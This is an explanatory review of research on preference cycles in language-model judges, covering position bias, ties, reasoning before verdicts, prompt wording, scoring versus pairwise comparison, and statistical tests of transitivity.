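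Mistral-Small-3.1 has 24 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion, so this gap also suggests that weaker judges produce more cycles. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Their appendix undermines it, at least for strict cycles, because both judges average about 1.3% without the tie band.

This is because GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose an answer by its position. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three verdicts. Averaging the two orders then left preferences close to 50%, which fall within the band and count as ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers, which produce a consistent ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo's SNTD was about twice as high, but a high SNTD isn't evidence of cycles.

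Yu and colleagues' results are also mixed. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, 81.51% of responses were in cyclic components, compared with 67.96% for the much larger Qwen2.5-Max. But the figure for Auto-J-13B was only 56.55%, even though it is built on Llama 2, an older and weaker model than either. Its developers trained it specifically as a judge, which may matter more than general ability, although one model is weak evidence for this.

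Newer models also don't clearly produce fewer cycles. The 1.3% to 2.5% of cyclic triples implied for GPT-5.2 is about the same as the 1.3% to 2.6% that Gupta and Kumar measured for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The two models judged different material under different rules, so GPT-5.2 could still be more consistent on the same task.

### Cycles in moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) compared newer models directly on a different kind of question. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they asked five models which of two wrongs is morally worse. Each wrong was a one-sentence scenario that violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care for others. The researchers used six sets of seven scenarios, from severe to mild, and each set made 21 pairs. They presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and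 60 in total.

They didn't count repeated answers. Instead, they read off the probability that the model would begin its reply with "1" or "2", and checked whether the choices with a probability above 50% fitted a single ranking. In 24 of the 60 sets, or 40%, they did not:

| Model | Sets of choices that fit no single ranking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, together | 19 of 36 |

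Random choices would fail to fit a ranking in 99.8% of sets of seven. The 40% is still much higher than the rates on RewardBench 2. Part of the reason is again set size, since seven options contain 35 triples and four options contain only four. The scenarios in a set were also fairly similar in severity, within about one point on a five-point scale. Wasson and colleagues also analysed the two presentation orders separately, so position bias could affect every choice. In eight of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, the choices fitted a ranking in one order but not in the other.

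GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures here, and fewer cycles than DeepSeek-V3.2 on RewardBench 2. Its preferences were also stronger. In six of its 12 sets, every choice fit a single ranking and had a probability of at least 90%. The same was true of two of the other four models' combined 48 sets. None of the models was allowed to reason before answering, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would help.

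Averaging hid most of the inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, the results for four of the five models each fit a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. About a third of Llama 4's triples were still cyclic after averaging, more than random guessing would produce.

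A rate of 40% or 5% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often people's choices form cycles. Wasson and colleagues cite research that found human choices, including moral ones, to be transitive. Those studies test whether a model of transitive preferences that allows for some error or changing moods can explain a person's choices. Someone can pass such a test and still occasionally give cyclic answers, so the result can't be compared with a cycle rate.

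The human verdicts collected for AlpacaEval can't show how often people produce cycles either. They cover about 650 questions with only two responses each, and finding a cycle requires comparisons among at least three. Human annotators agreed with each other on 65.7% of the comparisons, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite. With that much disagreement, a panel of people would probably produce some cycles on the same questions.

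### Rankings that depend on the baseline

The averaged results of Xu and colleagues contained no cycles among their 20 models, but the rankings were still unstable. AlpacaEval compares every model with a single baseline model and ranks them by how often they beat it. Xu and colleagues repeated the ranking with each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only four of the 20 models had the same rank every time. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two of the rankings.

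A ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers model A to model B 52% of the time, A to C 70% of the time, and B to C 72% of the time. A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the preferences are transitive. A ranks first if the baseline is A or B, but B ranks first if the baseline is C, by 72% to 70%. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out because it assumes that a stronger model does better against every opponent.

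Some of the reshuffling may be due to chance. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and some models are closer together than that. Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, are 0.9 points apart on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard. The number of models that never moved, four, is therefore a poor measure of how often the judge's preferences really conflict.

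Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. With 20 models, this takes 190 pairings on each instruction. They add up the judge's preferences for each pairing, counting a 70% preference as 0.7 of a win, fit a Bradley-Terry model to the totals, and convert the resulting strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. Because every pair meets equally often, this gives the same order as ranking the models by their average win rate against all opponents.

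To test the method, they compared its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. They used two measures of agreement, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's, with and without a correction for the judge's liking for long answers:

| Ranking method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
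| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

The last column follows from Kendall's correlation, which depends only on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. The round robin fixes four or five pairs, while the length correction fixes 17 or 18, so the systematic bias it corrects was a much bigger obstacle to agreement with people than the choice of baseline. Part of the round robin's gain may come from having more data, because each model faces 19 opponents instead of one. The gain doesn't seem to be specific to these 20 models. Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 random selections of models at each of several sizes, and without the length correction the round robin agreed better with Chatbot Arena on average at every size.

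A full tournament needs more matches as a leaderboard grows, so Xu and colleagues propose a version with fewer matches, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), modelled on chess tournaments that pair players with similar results. A new model first plays a random opponent to get a rough estimate of its strength. It then plays the model with the closest estimated strength, and the estimates change after each match. On a leaderboard of 20, a newcomer needs about five opponents instead of 19, and the agreement with Chatbot Arena is almost the same.

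In training, the pivot method also uses a fixed baseline within each group, so the rewards may change if a different response serves as the pivot. Comparing every pair, as in a round robin, removes this dependence but not the cycles.

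## Does the way the judge is asked create the cycles?

The way the judge is asked creates some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same answers to 805 instructions in two ways. They found strict cycles on 23 instructions when it gave its verdict straight away and on 47 when it reasoned in writing first. The order of the two responses, the option of a tie and the wording of the prompt also affect how often a judge contradicts itself.

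### The order of the responses

Suppose responses A, B and C are equally good and the judge always picks the one that comes first. If the developer puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle, though none of them reflects quality. A milder bias can also create a cycle when the responses are close in quality. If their qualities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and coming first adds 1 point, the same ordering makes A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A by 1 to 0.6.

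How many cycles this bias produces depends on how the developer arranges the pairs. A judge that always picks the first response would give these results:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order for each pair | 25% of triples are cyclic, as with coin flips |
| Order of a fixed list, with the earlier response always first | No cycles, and a ranking that copies the list |
| Both orders, with a changed verdict counting as a tie | No cycles, but every pair is a tie |
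| A ring in which each response comes first once, as in Nemotron 3 Nano's training | One cycle through all the responses |

In the ring, the bias helps each response once and hurts it once, so it mostly cancels out of the rewards. A fixed list is more misleading because it makes a biased judge look consistent. The algorithm in *Aligning with Logic* builds its preference graph this way, asking about each pair once with the earlier response first. With this method, Mistral-7B's judgments of summaries contained no cycle in 95.1% of sets of five. But swapping the order changed about 40% of its verdicts, so some of that consistency may come from position bias.

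Xu and colleagues grouped instructions by whether swapping the order of the responses reversed any of the judge's three verdicts. For the trio of models closest in quality, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 67 of the 588 instructions with a reversal (11.4%) and on one of the 217 without (0.5%). Across all 20 models, violations of transitivity also became more common as the judge's preferences shifted more with the order. This doesn't prove that position bias causes the violations, because reversals and cycles are both more likely when responses are close in quality.

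A better test is to change how the judge is asked. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for the closest trio. Some of it may come from averaging out random error, since the judge answers more than once.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations rose slightly. That judge chose by position so often that averaging turned many of its preferences into ties. The increase probably reflects more ties rather than more cycles.

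### Ties

Xu and colleagues also put the question to GPT-4-Turbo in six different ways, using the closest trio. Some prompts included a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4-Turbo had written for each instruction. Others asked for chain-of-thought, meaning written reasoning before the verdict. All the figures are out of 805 instructions:

| Prompt | No verdict changed with the order | Intransitive, with the tie band | Intransitive, without it |
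|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing ties increases intransitivity. This holds in three of the four comparisons, but the count fell from 153 to 144 with the tie band and no checklist. The large increases in the last column probably don't consist mainly of strict cycles, because a tie the judge declares outright can still count as a tie without the band.

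A forced choice may be slightly more accurate too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2. When the judge reasoned before answering, it agreed with the labels 74.2% of the time with two options, 73.2% with a tie as a third option, and 70.0% with five options.

Many ties arise because a developer records one whenever the two orders give different verdicts. *TrustJudge* avoids this by adding up the judge's probabilities before choosing a verdict. In one of its examples, the judge compares two travel posts about Hawaii. With the incoherent post first, it gives a probability of 0.24 to that post, 0.64 to the better one and 0.13 to a tie (the figures are rounded). Suppose the swapped order gave 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10:

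| Outcome | Incoherent post first | Better post first (invented figures) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent post wins | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Better post wins | 0.64 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| Tie | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The usual method would record a tie because each post wins once. *TrustJudge* instead chooses the outcome with the highest sum, so the judge's clear preference in one order outweighs its slight preference in the other, and the better post wins.

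With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the share of intransitive sets from 15.22% to 4.40% among sets of five responses and from 7.23% to 1.94% among sets of four. Across the four judges in the main test, the share among sets of four fell by between 73% and 81%. These figures combine strict cycles with violations that involve ties, so they don't show how many strict cycles disappeared.

Breaking ties by coin flip would also remove many violations. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. If a coin decides the two ties, the result is a cycle only when B beats A and C beats B, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of these violations would disappear without any new information about quality. Coin flips would also create some new cycles among responses that were all tied, so the overall reduction would be somewhat smaller.

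Another version of *TrustJudge* suggests that much of the reduction comes from breaking ties. It keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, meaning the text is more predictable to the model. Predictability has no obvious connection with which response is better, yet this version reduced Llama-3.1-70B's share for sets of four to 2.18%, almost as low as the 1.94% from adding probabilities.

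Wang, Zhang and Choi provide stronger evidence that the probabilities contain useful information. They give half a point for a tie, so breaking ties at random would not improve accuracy on average. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined its most likely verdict from each order, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. Adding probabilities therefore recovers real preferences from many pairs that would otherwise be ties. However, the method doesn't force those preferences to be transitive, and some violations remain.

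### Reasoning before the verdict

In the six-prompt test, chain-of-thought prompting reduced GPT-4-Turbo's position bias but made its preferences less transitive. The number of instructions on which its verdicts didn't depend on answer order rose from 217 to 301, while its intransitive cases rose from 68 to 153. Position bias therefore can't be the only cause of intransitivity.

*Aligning with Logic* found the same increase in cycles with ten other judges on three tasks: comparing summaries, ranking documents by relevance and putting events in order. In 29 of the 30 combinations of judge and task, fewer sets of five were free of cycles when the judge reasoned first. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on documents, where the share of cycle-free sets stayed at 89.9%. On summaries, Gemma's share fell from 94.8% to 74.0%, and the average over all ten judges fell from about 91% to 64%. Gemma's agreement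 with human verdicts on summaries hardly changed (73.8% to 73.5%), so the problem would not have shown up in a test of accuracy alone.

The paper suggests that reasoning lets the judge's standards vary from one comparison to the next. In the example of the three answers about the sky, the judge might write about accuracy when it compares A with B and B with C, but about completeness when it compares C with A. It would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers could test this directly by labeling the main criterion in each written explanation and checking whether cycles are more common when the criterion changes between comparisons.

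At least two other explanations are possible. One is that reasoning makes the judge more certain. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured GPT-4o's preferences on RewardBench on a scale from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

Averaging over both orders is less useful when the judge is nearly certain of each verdict. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives A a 90% chance of winning in one order and 40% in the other. The average is 65%, a clear preference for A. If reasoning pushes these figures to 99.9% and 0.1%, the average is 50%. This counts as a tie if the tie band is used, but otherwise tiny differences decide the winner almost at random. This could explain part of the increase in Xu and colleagues' results, where 152 of the 153 intransitive cases came from instructions where swapping the order reversed a verdict.

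An explanation based on averaging over two orders can't account for the results in *Aligning with Logic*, which doesn't average. There, reasoning may have reduced position bias and so exposed inconsistency that the bias had hidden. On the document task, nine of the ten judges became less sensitive to order when they reasoned, and eight of those nine also produced more cycles. But on summaries, Gemma-2-9B became more sensitive to order when it reasoned and still produced more cycles, so this explanation is incomplete too.

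Leaving out the reasoning can make a judge more or less accurate. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o chose the right response on RewardBench more often without it (90.5% against 88.6%). But leaving it out lowered the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, another set of human preferences.

Models trained to reason at length may behave differently from ordinary models that are only told to explain themselves. *TrustJudge* tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its preferences were intransitive on 44.61% of sets of four responses, compared with 20.26% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that training on mathematics weakened the model's ability to judge.

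The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the prompt asked both models for a short explanation before the verdict. The figures also include violations that involve ties. And an 8-billion-parameter model from early 2025 is weak evidence about the far more capable reasoning models of 2026. A useful test would give a current model the same pairs with different amounts of reasoning, and count strict cycles separately.

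### The wording of the prompt

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four different judging prompts on RewardBench 2. The more accurate prompts also produced cycles on more of the questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |

The paper attributes this to ties. A prompt that encourages the judge to pick a winner produces more verdicts, including more wrong ones. A prompt that leads to many ties leaves fewer decided pairs that could form a cycle, since a cycle of three needs a winner in all three pairs. If ties fell on random pairs, P4 would need about 30% fewer decided pairs than P2 to explain the difference in CIR. Fewer ties might be enough, because they tend to fall on the close pairs that are most likely to cause cycles.

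Ties explain the accuracy figures less well. The paper's accuracy measure leaves out ties, so a cautious judge that decided only the easy pairs should score higher, not lower. P4 may be a worse prompt. Four prompts are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and consistency, but the results show that a developer shouldn't choose a prompt by CIR alone.

Small changes in wording can also reverse individual verdicts. *Aligning with Logic* asked models which of two summaries was more coherent, and then which was less coherent. Llama-3-8B's two answers were compatible on 48.9% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V2's on 84.9%. A developer who used both wordings to compare the same group of responses could create cycles that neither wording would produce alone.

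More specific instructions don't reliably help. In the six-prompt test, a checklist left the number of strict cycles at 23 when the judge gave only a verdict. When the judge reasoned first, the checklist raised the count from 47 to 52. Zhang and colleagues found fewer cycles when their judge assessed each checklist item separately, so it may matter whether the judge has to combine the items itself.

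### Scores and lists instead of pairs

Pointwise scoring produces no cycles if the judge scores each response once and the developer ranks the responses by score. This remains true if the developer uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

Cycles can return if the developer compares whole distributions of scores. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give each of three scores to a response:

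| Response | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If we draw one score for each response, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Choosing the response more likely to score higher therefore produces a cycle, even though all three have the same average score. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this method and note that it can be intransitive.

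A judge's scores also often conflict with its pairwise verdicts. In *TrustJudge*, Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its verdicts on 23.32% of pairs. These include pairs where the judge scored both responses equally but preferred one in the pairwise comparison, so part of the problem is that five scores are too few to express small differences. In one example, the judge gave a response a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4. The usual method records a 3, while the average weighted by probability is 3.38. Using weighted averages on a 100-point scale reduced the conflicts to 14.89% of pairs.

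Whether scoring responses or comparing them in pairs is more accurate seems to depend on the judge. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 88.0% with weighted average scores and 90.5% when it picked the better of two responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores were more accurate, at 79.3% against 74.2%. A developer with a small judge might therefore avoid cycles and gain accuracy by using scores.

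The evidence from training is mixed. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on either scores from 1 to 10 or pairwise win rates, and left any cycles in place. They ran each method five times:

| Reward | Arena-Hard | WritingBench | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 48.4 | 8.12 | 7.93 | 7.39 |
| Win rates | 51.6 | 8.44 | 7.58 | 7.10 |

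Win rates were the better reward on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and on WritingBench, while scores were better on MT-Bench's conversations. Scores were therefore not the better reward overall, even though they are free of cycles. Ties may be one reason, because responses with the same score get the same reward. On RewardBench, where one response in each pair is supposed to be better, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%, even with a nine-point scale.

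Finer scores seem to improve training. *TrustJudge* used scores to choose the training pairs for DPO. Replacing five-point scores with weighted averages on a 100-point scale raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.93% to 24.16%. The paper describes the improvement over the five-point scale as 16.21 points, but that figure is the gain over the model before DPO.

A developer can also ask the judge to rank all the responses in one list, which can't contain a cycle. GPT-4o's lists matched human preferences on MT-Bench 86.8% of the time, close to its best pairwise result of 87.3%. Asking it to compare every pair before writing the list lowered agreement to 83.7%. But Wang, Zhang and Choi found the most position bias when the judge wrote the list directly. Liu and colleagues' models scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard when trained with lists than with win rates, at 49.4 against 51.6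 for Qwen3-14B and 50.8 against 51.9 for Qwen3-8B.

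## Are the cycles random error or a real feature of the judge's preferences?

The cycles probably come from both random error and the judge's actual preferences. Random errors are enough to produce some cycles, and repeating each comparison would average those errors out. But language models also have preferences that fit no single ranking even after researchers have removed or averaged out the randomness, and further repetition can't recover a ranking from them.

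### A true ranking with random errors

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the cycle incidence rate, give the fullest account of cycles as errors. They assume that the responses to a prompt have a true ranking and that each verdict independently matches it with probability *p*.

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C. Three verdicts can combine in eight ways, and two of these are cycles:

| Verdicts | Errors | Probability |
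|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | One (C over A) | *p*²(1 − *p*) |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | Two (B over A, C over B) | *p*(1 − *p*)² |

Adding the two gives *p*(1 − *p*) × (*p* + 1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). If the judge is right 90% of the time, 9% of triples are cyclic, compared with 25% if it chooses at random.

If the correct ranking is A, B, C, a single error creates a cycle only when the judge prefers C to A. If the judge gets only A and B the wrong way round, its verdicts give the ranking B, A, C, which is wrong but consistent.

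Wrong verdicts therefore tend to be part of more cycles than right ones. Suppose a judge with *p* = 0.9 compares eight responses and wrongly prefers the worst to the best. Each of the six responses in between completes a cycle if the judge ranks it correctly against both, which happens with probability 0.9², or 81%. The wrong verdict is therefore part of 4.9 cycles on average. If the judge had correctly preferred the best response, it would have to make two further errors to complete a cycle with any of the six, and the average would be 0.06.

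Liu and colleagues state that this holds however close the two responses are in the ranking, but it fails for neighbours. If the judge swaps the fourth and fifth responses, no response ranks between them to expose the mistake. Each of the other six responses has a 9% chance of completing a cycle whether or not the judge orders the pair correctly, so cycles can reveal a large error but not a swap of two neighbours.

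Liu and colleagues tested their reasoning in a simulation with 8 to 12 responses and values of *p* from 0.70 to 0.90. In each trial, an algorithm ranked the responses, mainly by wins minus losses, and removed every verdict that contradicted the ranking. On average, 85.2% of the removed verdicts were errors, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. The first figure rose from 76.3% with eight responses to 91.6% with 12, because in a larger group there are more responses against which to detect an error.

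The simulation shows that the algorithm finds errors when they are independent and equally likely on every pair. Because the simulated verdicts were generated under those assumptions, the result isn't evidence that a real judge's errors follow them. The 85.2% also leaves out errors the algorithm missed, such as a swap of two neighbouring items that left the ranking consistent.

### Too few cycles for independent errors

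Liu and colleagues' results also let us compare the observed rate of cycles with the rate that independent errors would produce, a check they don't make themselves. With their main prompt, Qwen3-32B chose the right response in 85.7% of comparisons and produced a cycle on 6.7% of prompts. The figure to compare with that 6.7% is the share of prompts that would have a cycle if every verdict had an independent 14.3% chance of being wrong.

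Four responses have 24 possible rankings. One of them is the true ranking, three differ from it on one pair, five differ on two pairs, and so on. The chance that the verdicts form any consistent ranking is

*p*⁶ + 3*p*⁵*q* + 5*p*⁴*q*² + 6*p*³*q*³ + 5*p*²*q*⁴ + 3*pq*⁵ + *q*⁶,

where *q* = 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.857, this comes to 66%. The judge should have produced a cycle on about 34% of prompts, five times as many as it did.

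A cycle rate of 6.7% requires a *p* of about 0.98, which means the judge would depart from its own ranking on only about 2% of comparisons. But 14% of its verdicts were wrong, so most of its mistakes seem consistent with one another and create no cycles. A judge that always preferred the longer response would make many mistakes of this kind.

This is compatible with the error account, because Liu and colleagues define *p* separately from accuracy. A consistent bias lowers accuracy but not *p*. Still, it means that cycles reveal only a small part of the judge's errors.

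One of the calculation's three weaknesses is that it ignores ties, although about 8% of pairs in the study had no winner. If ties fell on random pairs, the expected rate would drop from 34% to about 28%, still far above 6.7%.

The accuracy figure also covers only half the pairs, because RewardBench 2 doesn't rank the three rejected responses against each other. Those three may have no true order. But the judge can't have been choosing among them at random, since that alone would have produced a cycle on at least 13% of prompts, even if every tie had been between two of them.

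The most serious weakness is the assumption that every pair is equally hard. A judge that picks at random between the best two of three responses, but judges the other two pairs correctly, would choose the response marked as better in 83% of comparisons and never produce a cycle. A judge with a low cycle rate may therefore still choose at random often, as long as it does so only between neighbours in the ranking.

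In practice, errors seem concentrated on close pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports on a model called JEV that compares pairs of statements from political science studies. When JEV gave its choice a probability between 50% and 70%, swapping the two statements changed the winner in 11.5% of cases. Above 95%, swapping them almost never changed it.

### Several criteria in one verdict

As the three answers about the sky showed, a judge that weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without making any error. Suppose it scores those answers out of 10 on each criterion. For accuracy, clarity and completeness, A gets 9, 4 and 6, B gets 7, 8 and 3, and C gets 4, 6 and 7. The verdicts depend on how the judge combines the scores:

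| Comparison | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Winner by number of criteria | Winner by total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A by 2 | B by 4 | A by 3 | A | A (19 to 18) |
| B and C | B by 3 | B by 2 | C by 4 | B | B (18 to 17) |
| C and A | A by 5 | C by 2 | C by 1 | C | A (19 to 17) |

A judge that counts how many criteria each answer wins will produce the same cycle every time, while one that adds up the scores will rank the answers A, B, C. Several criteria therefore lead to a cycle only if the judge ignores how large the differences are or combines the criteria differently from pair to pair.

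People sometimes choose the option that is better on more criteria. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the direction expected from this rule.

Amos Tversky described another way preference cycles can arise in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. When two gambles were close, some people ignored the small difference in the odds and took the larger prize. When the gambles were far apart, they noticed the odds and took the safer one. A series of small steps towards larger prizes therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the one they started with.

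Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reconsidered Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so a cyclic set of answers doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic, and the same problem arises with AI judges.

Liu and colleagues' main prompt could lead a judge to behave like Tversky's gamblers. It lists five criteria, with weights from 30% for factual accuracy down to 10% for handling ambiguity. A judge that only added up weighted scores would never produce a cycle. But the prompt also includes an instruction to let accuracy decide if one response has significant errors and the other doesn't. A judge might decide what is "significant" by comparing the two responses, and it would then overlook small gaps in accuracy but let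 large ones settle the verdict.

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles typically indicate random error when the judge evaluates a single dimension, but the judge's prompt doesn't ask for that kind of evaluation. They acknowledge in an appendix that responses can excel in different ways, and that their method may then remove valid verdicts. They also cite a training result as support for random error, but the difference (51.0 against 51.6 on Arena-Hard) is smaller than the variation between runs.

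Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of combining criteria more directly by comparing two conditions. In the first, which reduced cycles, the judge assessed each checklist item separately, and the researchers looked for cycles within each item. In the second, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score for how much it preferred one response to the other.

The multi-criterion account predicts this reduction, but the reduction doesn't prove it. A question about one item may also be easier, so the judge may make fewer random errors. More ties could also have reduced the cycles, but that is unlikely here because ties tend to leave more cases without a Condorcet winner, and the share of such cases fell.

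The cycles that remained within single items could be random errors, or they could arise because an item combines several qualities. An item such as "Is the tone suitable?" might cover both politeness and formality. Judging items separately also can't guarantee a consistent overall ranking. If a developer counts how many items each response wins, the cycle in the table comes back.

### Cycles without sampling noise

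Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable word. Xu and colleagues found cycles even at this setting. They suggest that when responses are similar in quality, the judge's hidden criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors.

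The evidence for this is thin. It rests on intransitive verdicts where swapping the order of the two answers reversed no preference, and there was only one such case for the closest trio of models.

A temperature of 0 also causes errors to repeat instead of removing them. If an irrelevant phrase makes the judge prefer one response, it will do so every time the judge sees that pair. The resulting cycle is stable, but it doesn't come from a trade-off between accuracy and clarity.

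Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling noise by reading the choice probabilities directly. They found that 24 of 60 sets of moral choices fit no ranking. Random variation around one ranking can't explain these cases, because it could produce cycles in individual answers but not in the probabilities.

They also tested whether a model might have several rankings, each of them consistent, and draw one at random whenever it answers. If it drew A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time.

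Such a mixture still has to obey a rule. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. With seven options there are further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer check whether each set of probabilities could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings:

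| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, together | 17 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

The mixture fits fewer sets than the single ranking, even though a single ranking is the simplest mixture, because the two tests constrain the probabilities differently. The single-ranking test requires only that the favoured choices agree with a ranking, however strong or weak the preferences are. The mixture test requires the exact percentages to fit together. A model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, passes the single-ranking test and fails the mixture test.

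These results show that a model's preferences can be intransitive without any randomness in the sampling, but not that competing moral principles are the cause. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, so much of the structure in the choices came from that order.

### Repeating each comparison

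The best way to tell random error from cyclic preferences is to ask the judge about each pair many times and see whether the majority verdicts still form a cycle. Cycles should disappear as errors average out if the judge has a ranking and makes random errors, but should become clearer if its preferences are cyclic.

The table gives the chance that the majority verdicts on three responses form a cycle. "Ranking" means that the judge favours the better response in every pair, and "cycle" means that it favours A over B, B over C and C over A. The percentages in the headings are how often a single verdict goes to the favoured response:

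| Verdicts per pair | Ranking, 90% | Cycle, 90% | Ranking, 60% | Cycle, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 73% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 97% | 22% | 35% |
| 25 | 0% | 100% | 13% | 61% |
| 101 | 0% | 100% | 2% | 94% |

Five verdicts per pair are enough to distinguish a real cycle from random error when the judge's preferences are strong. When they are weak, a single round of comparisons provides almost no evidence, because a judge with cyclic preferences and a judge with consistent preferences who makes random errors both produce a cycle about a quarter of the time. Even 25 verdicts per pair then leave considerable doubt. Close pairs need the most repetition because they are the most likely to form cycles.

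The property under test, which statisticians call weak stochastic transitivity, is that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Pairs near 50% are also hard to test formally. According to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), an earlier test assumed that no pair was exactly even, so it offered no guarantee when one was. The paper proposes a new test and derives its false-positive rate in large samples for any number of items.

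A few researchers have run tests of this kind on language models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a series of choice experiments. The models' preferences were mostly transitive, and the violations occurred only in the versions trained for chat or to follow instructions, the kind that developers use as judges.

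*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the largest test of repeated comparisons. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question, several times each.

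The researchers then found that, in nearly all cases, one ranking with independent noise could not explain the results. This remained true when they analysed each wording and order separately. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

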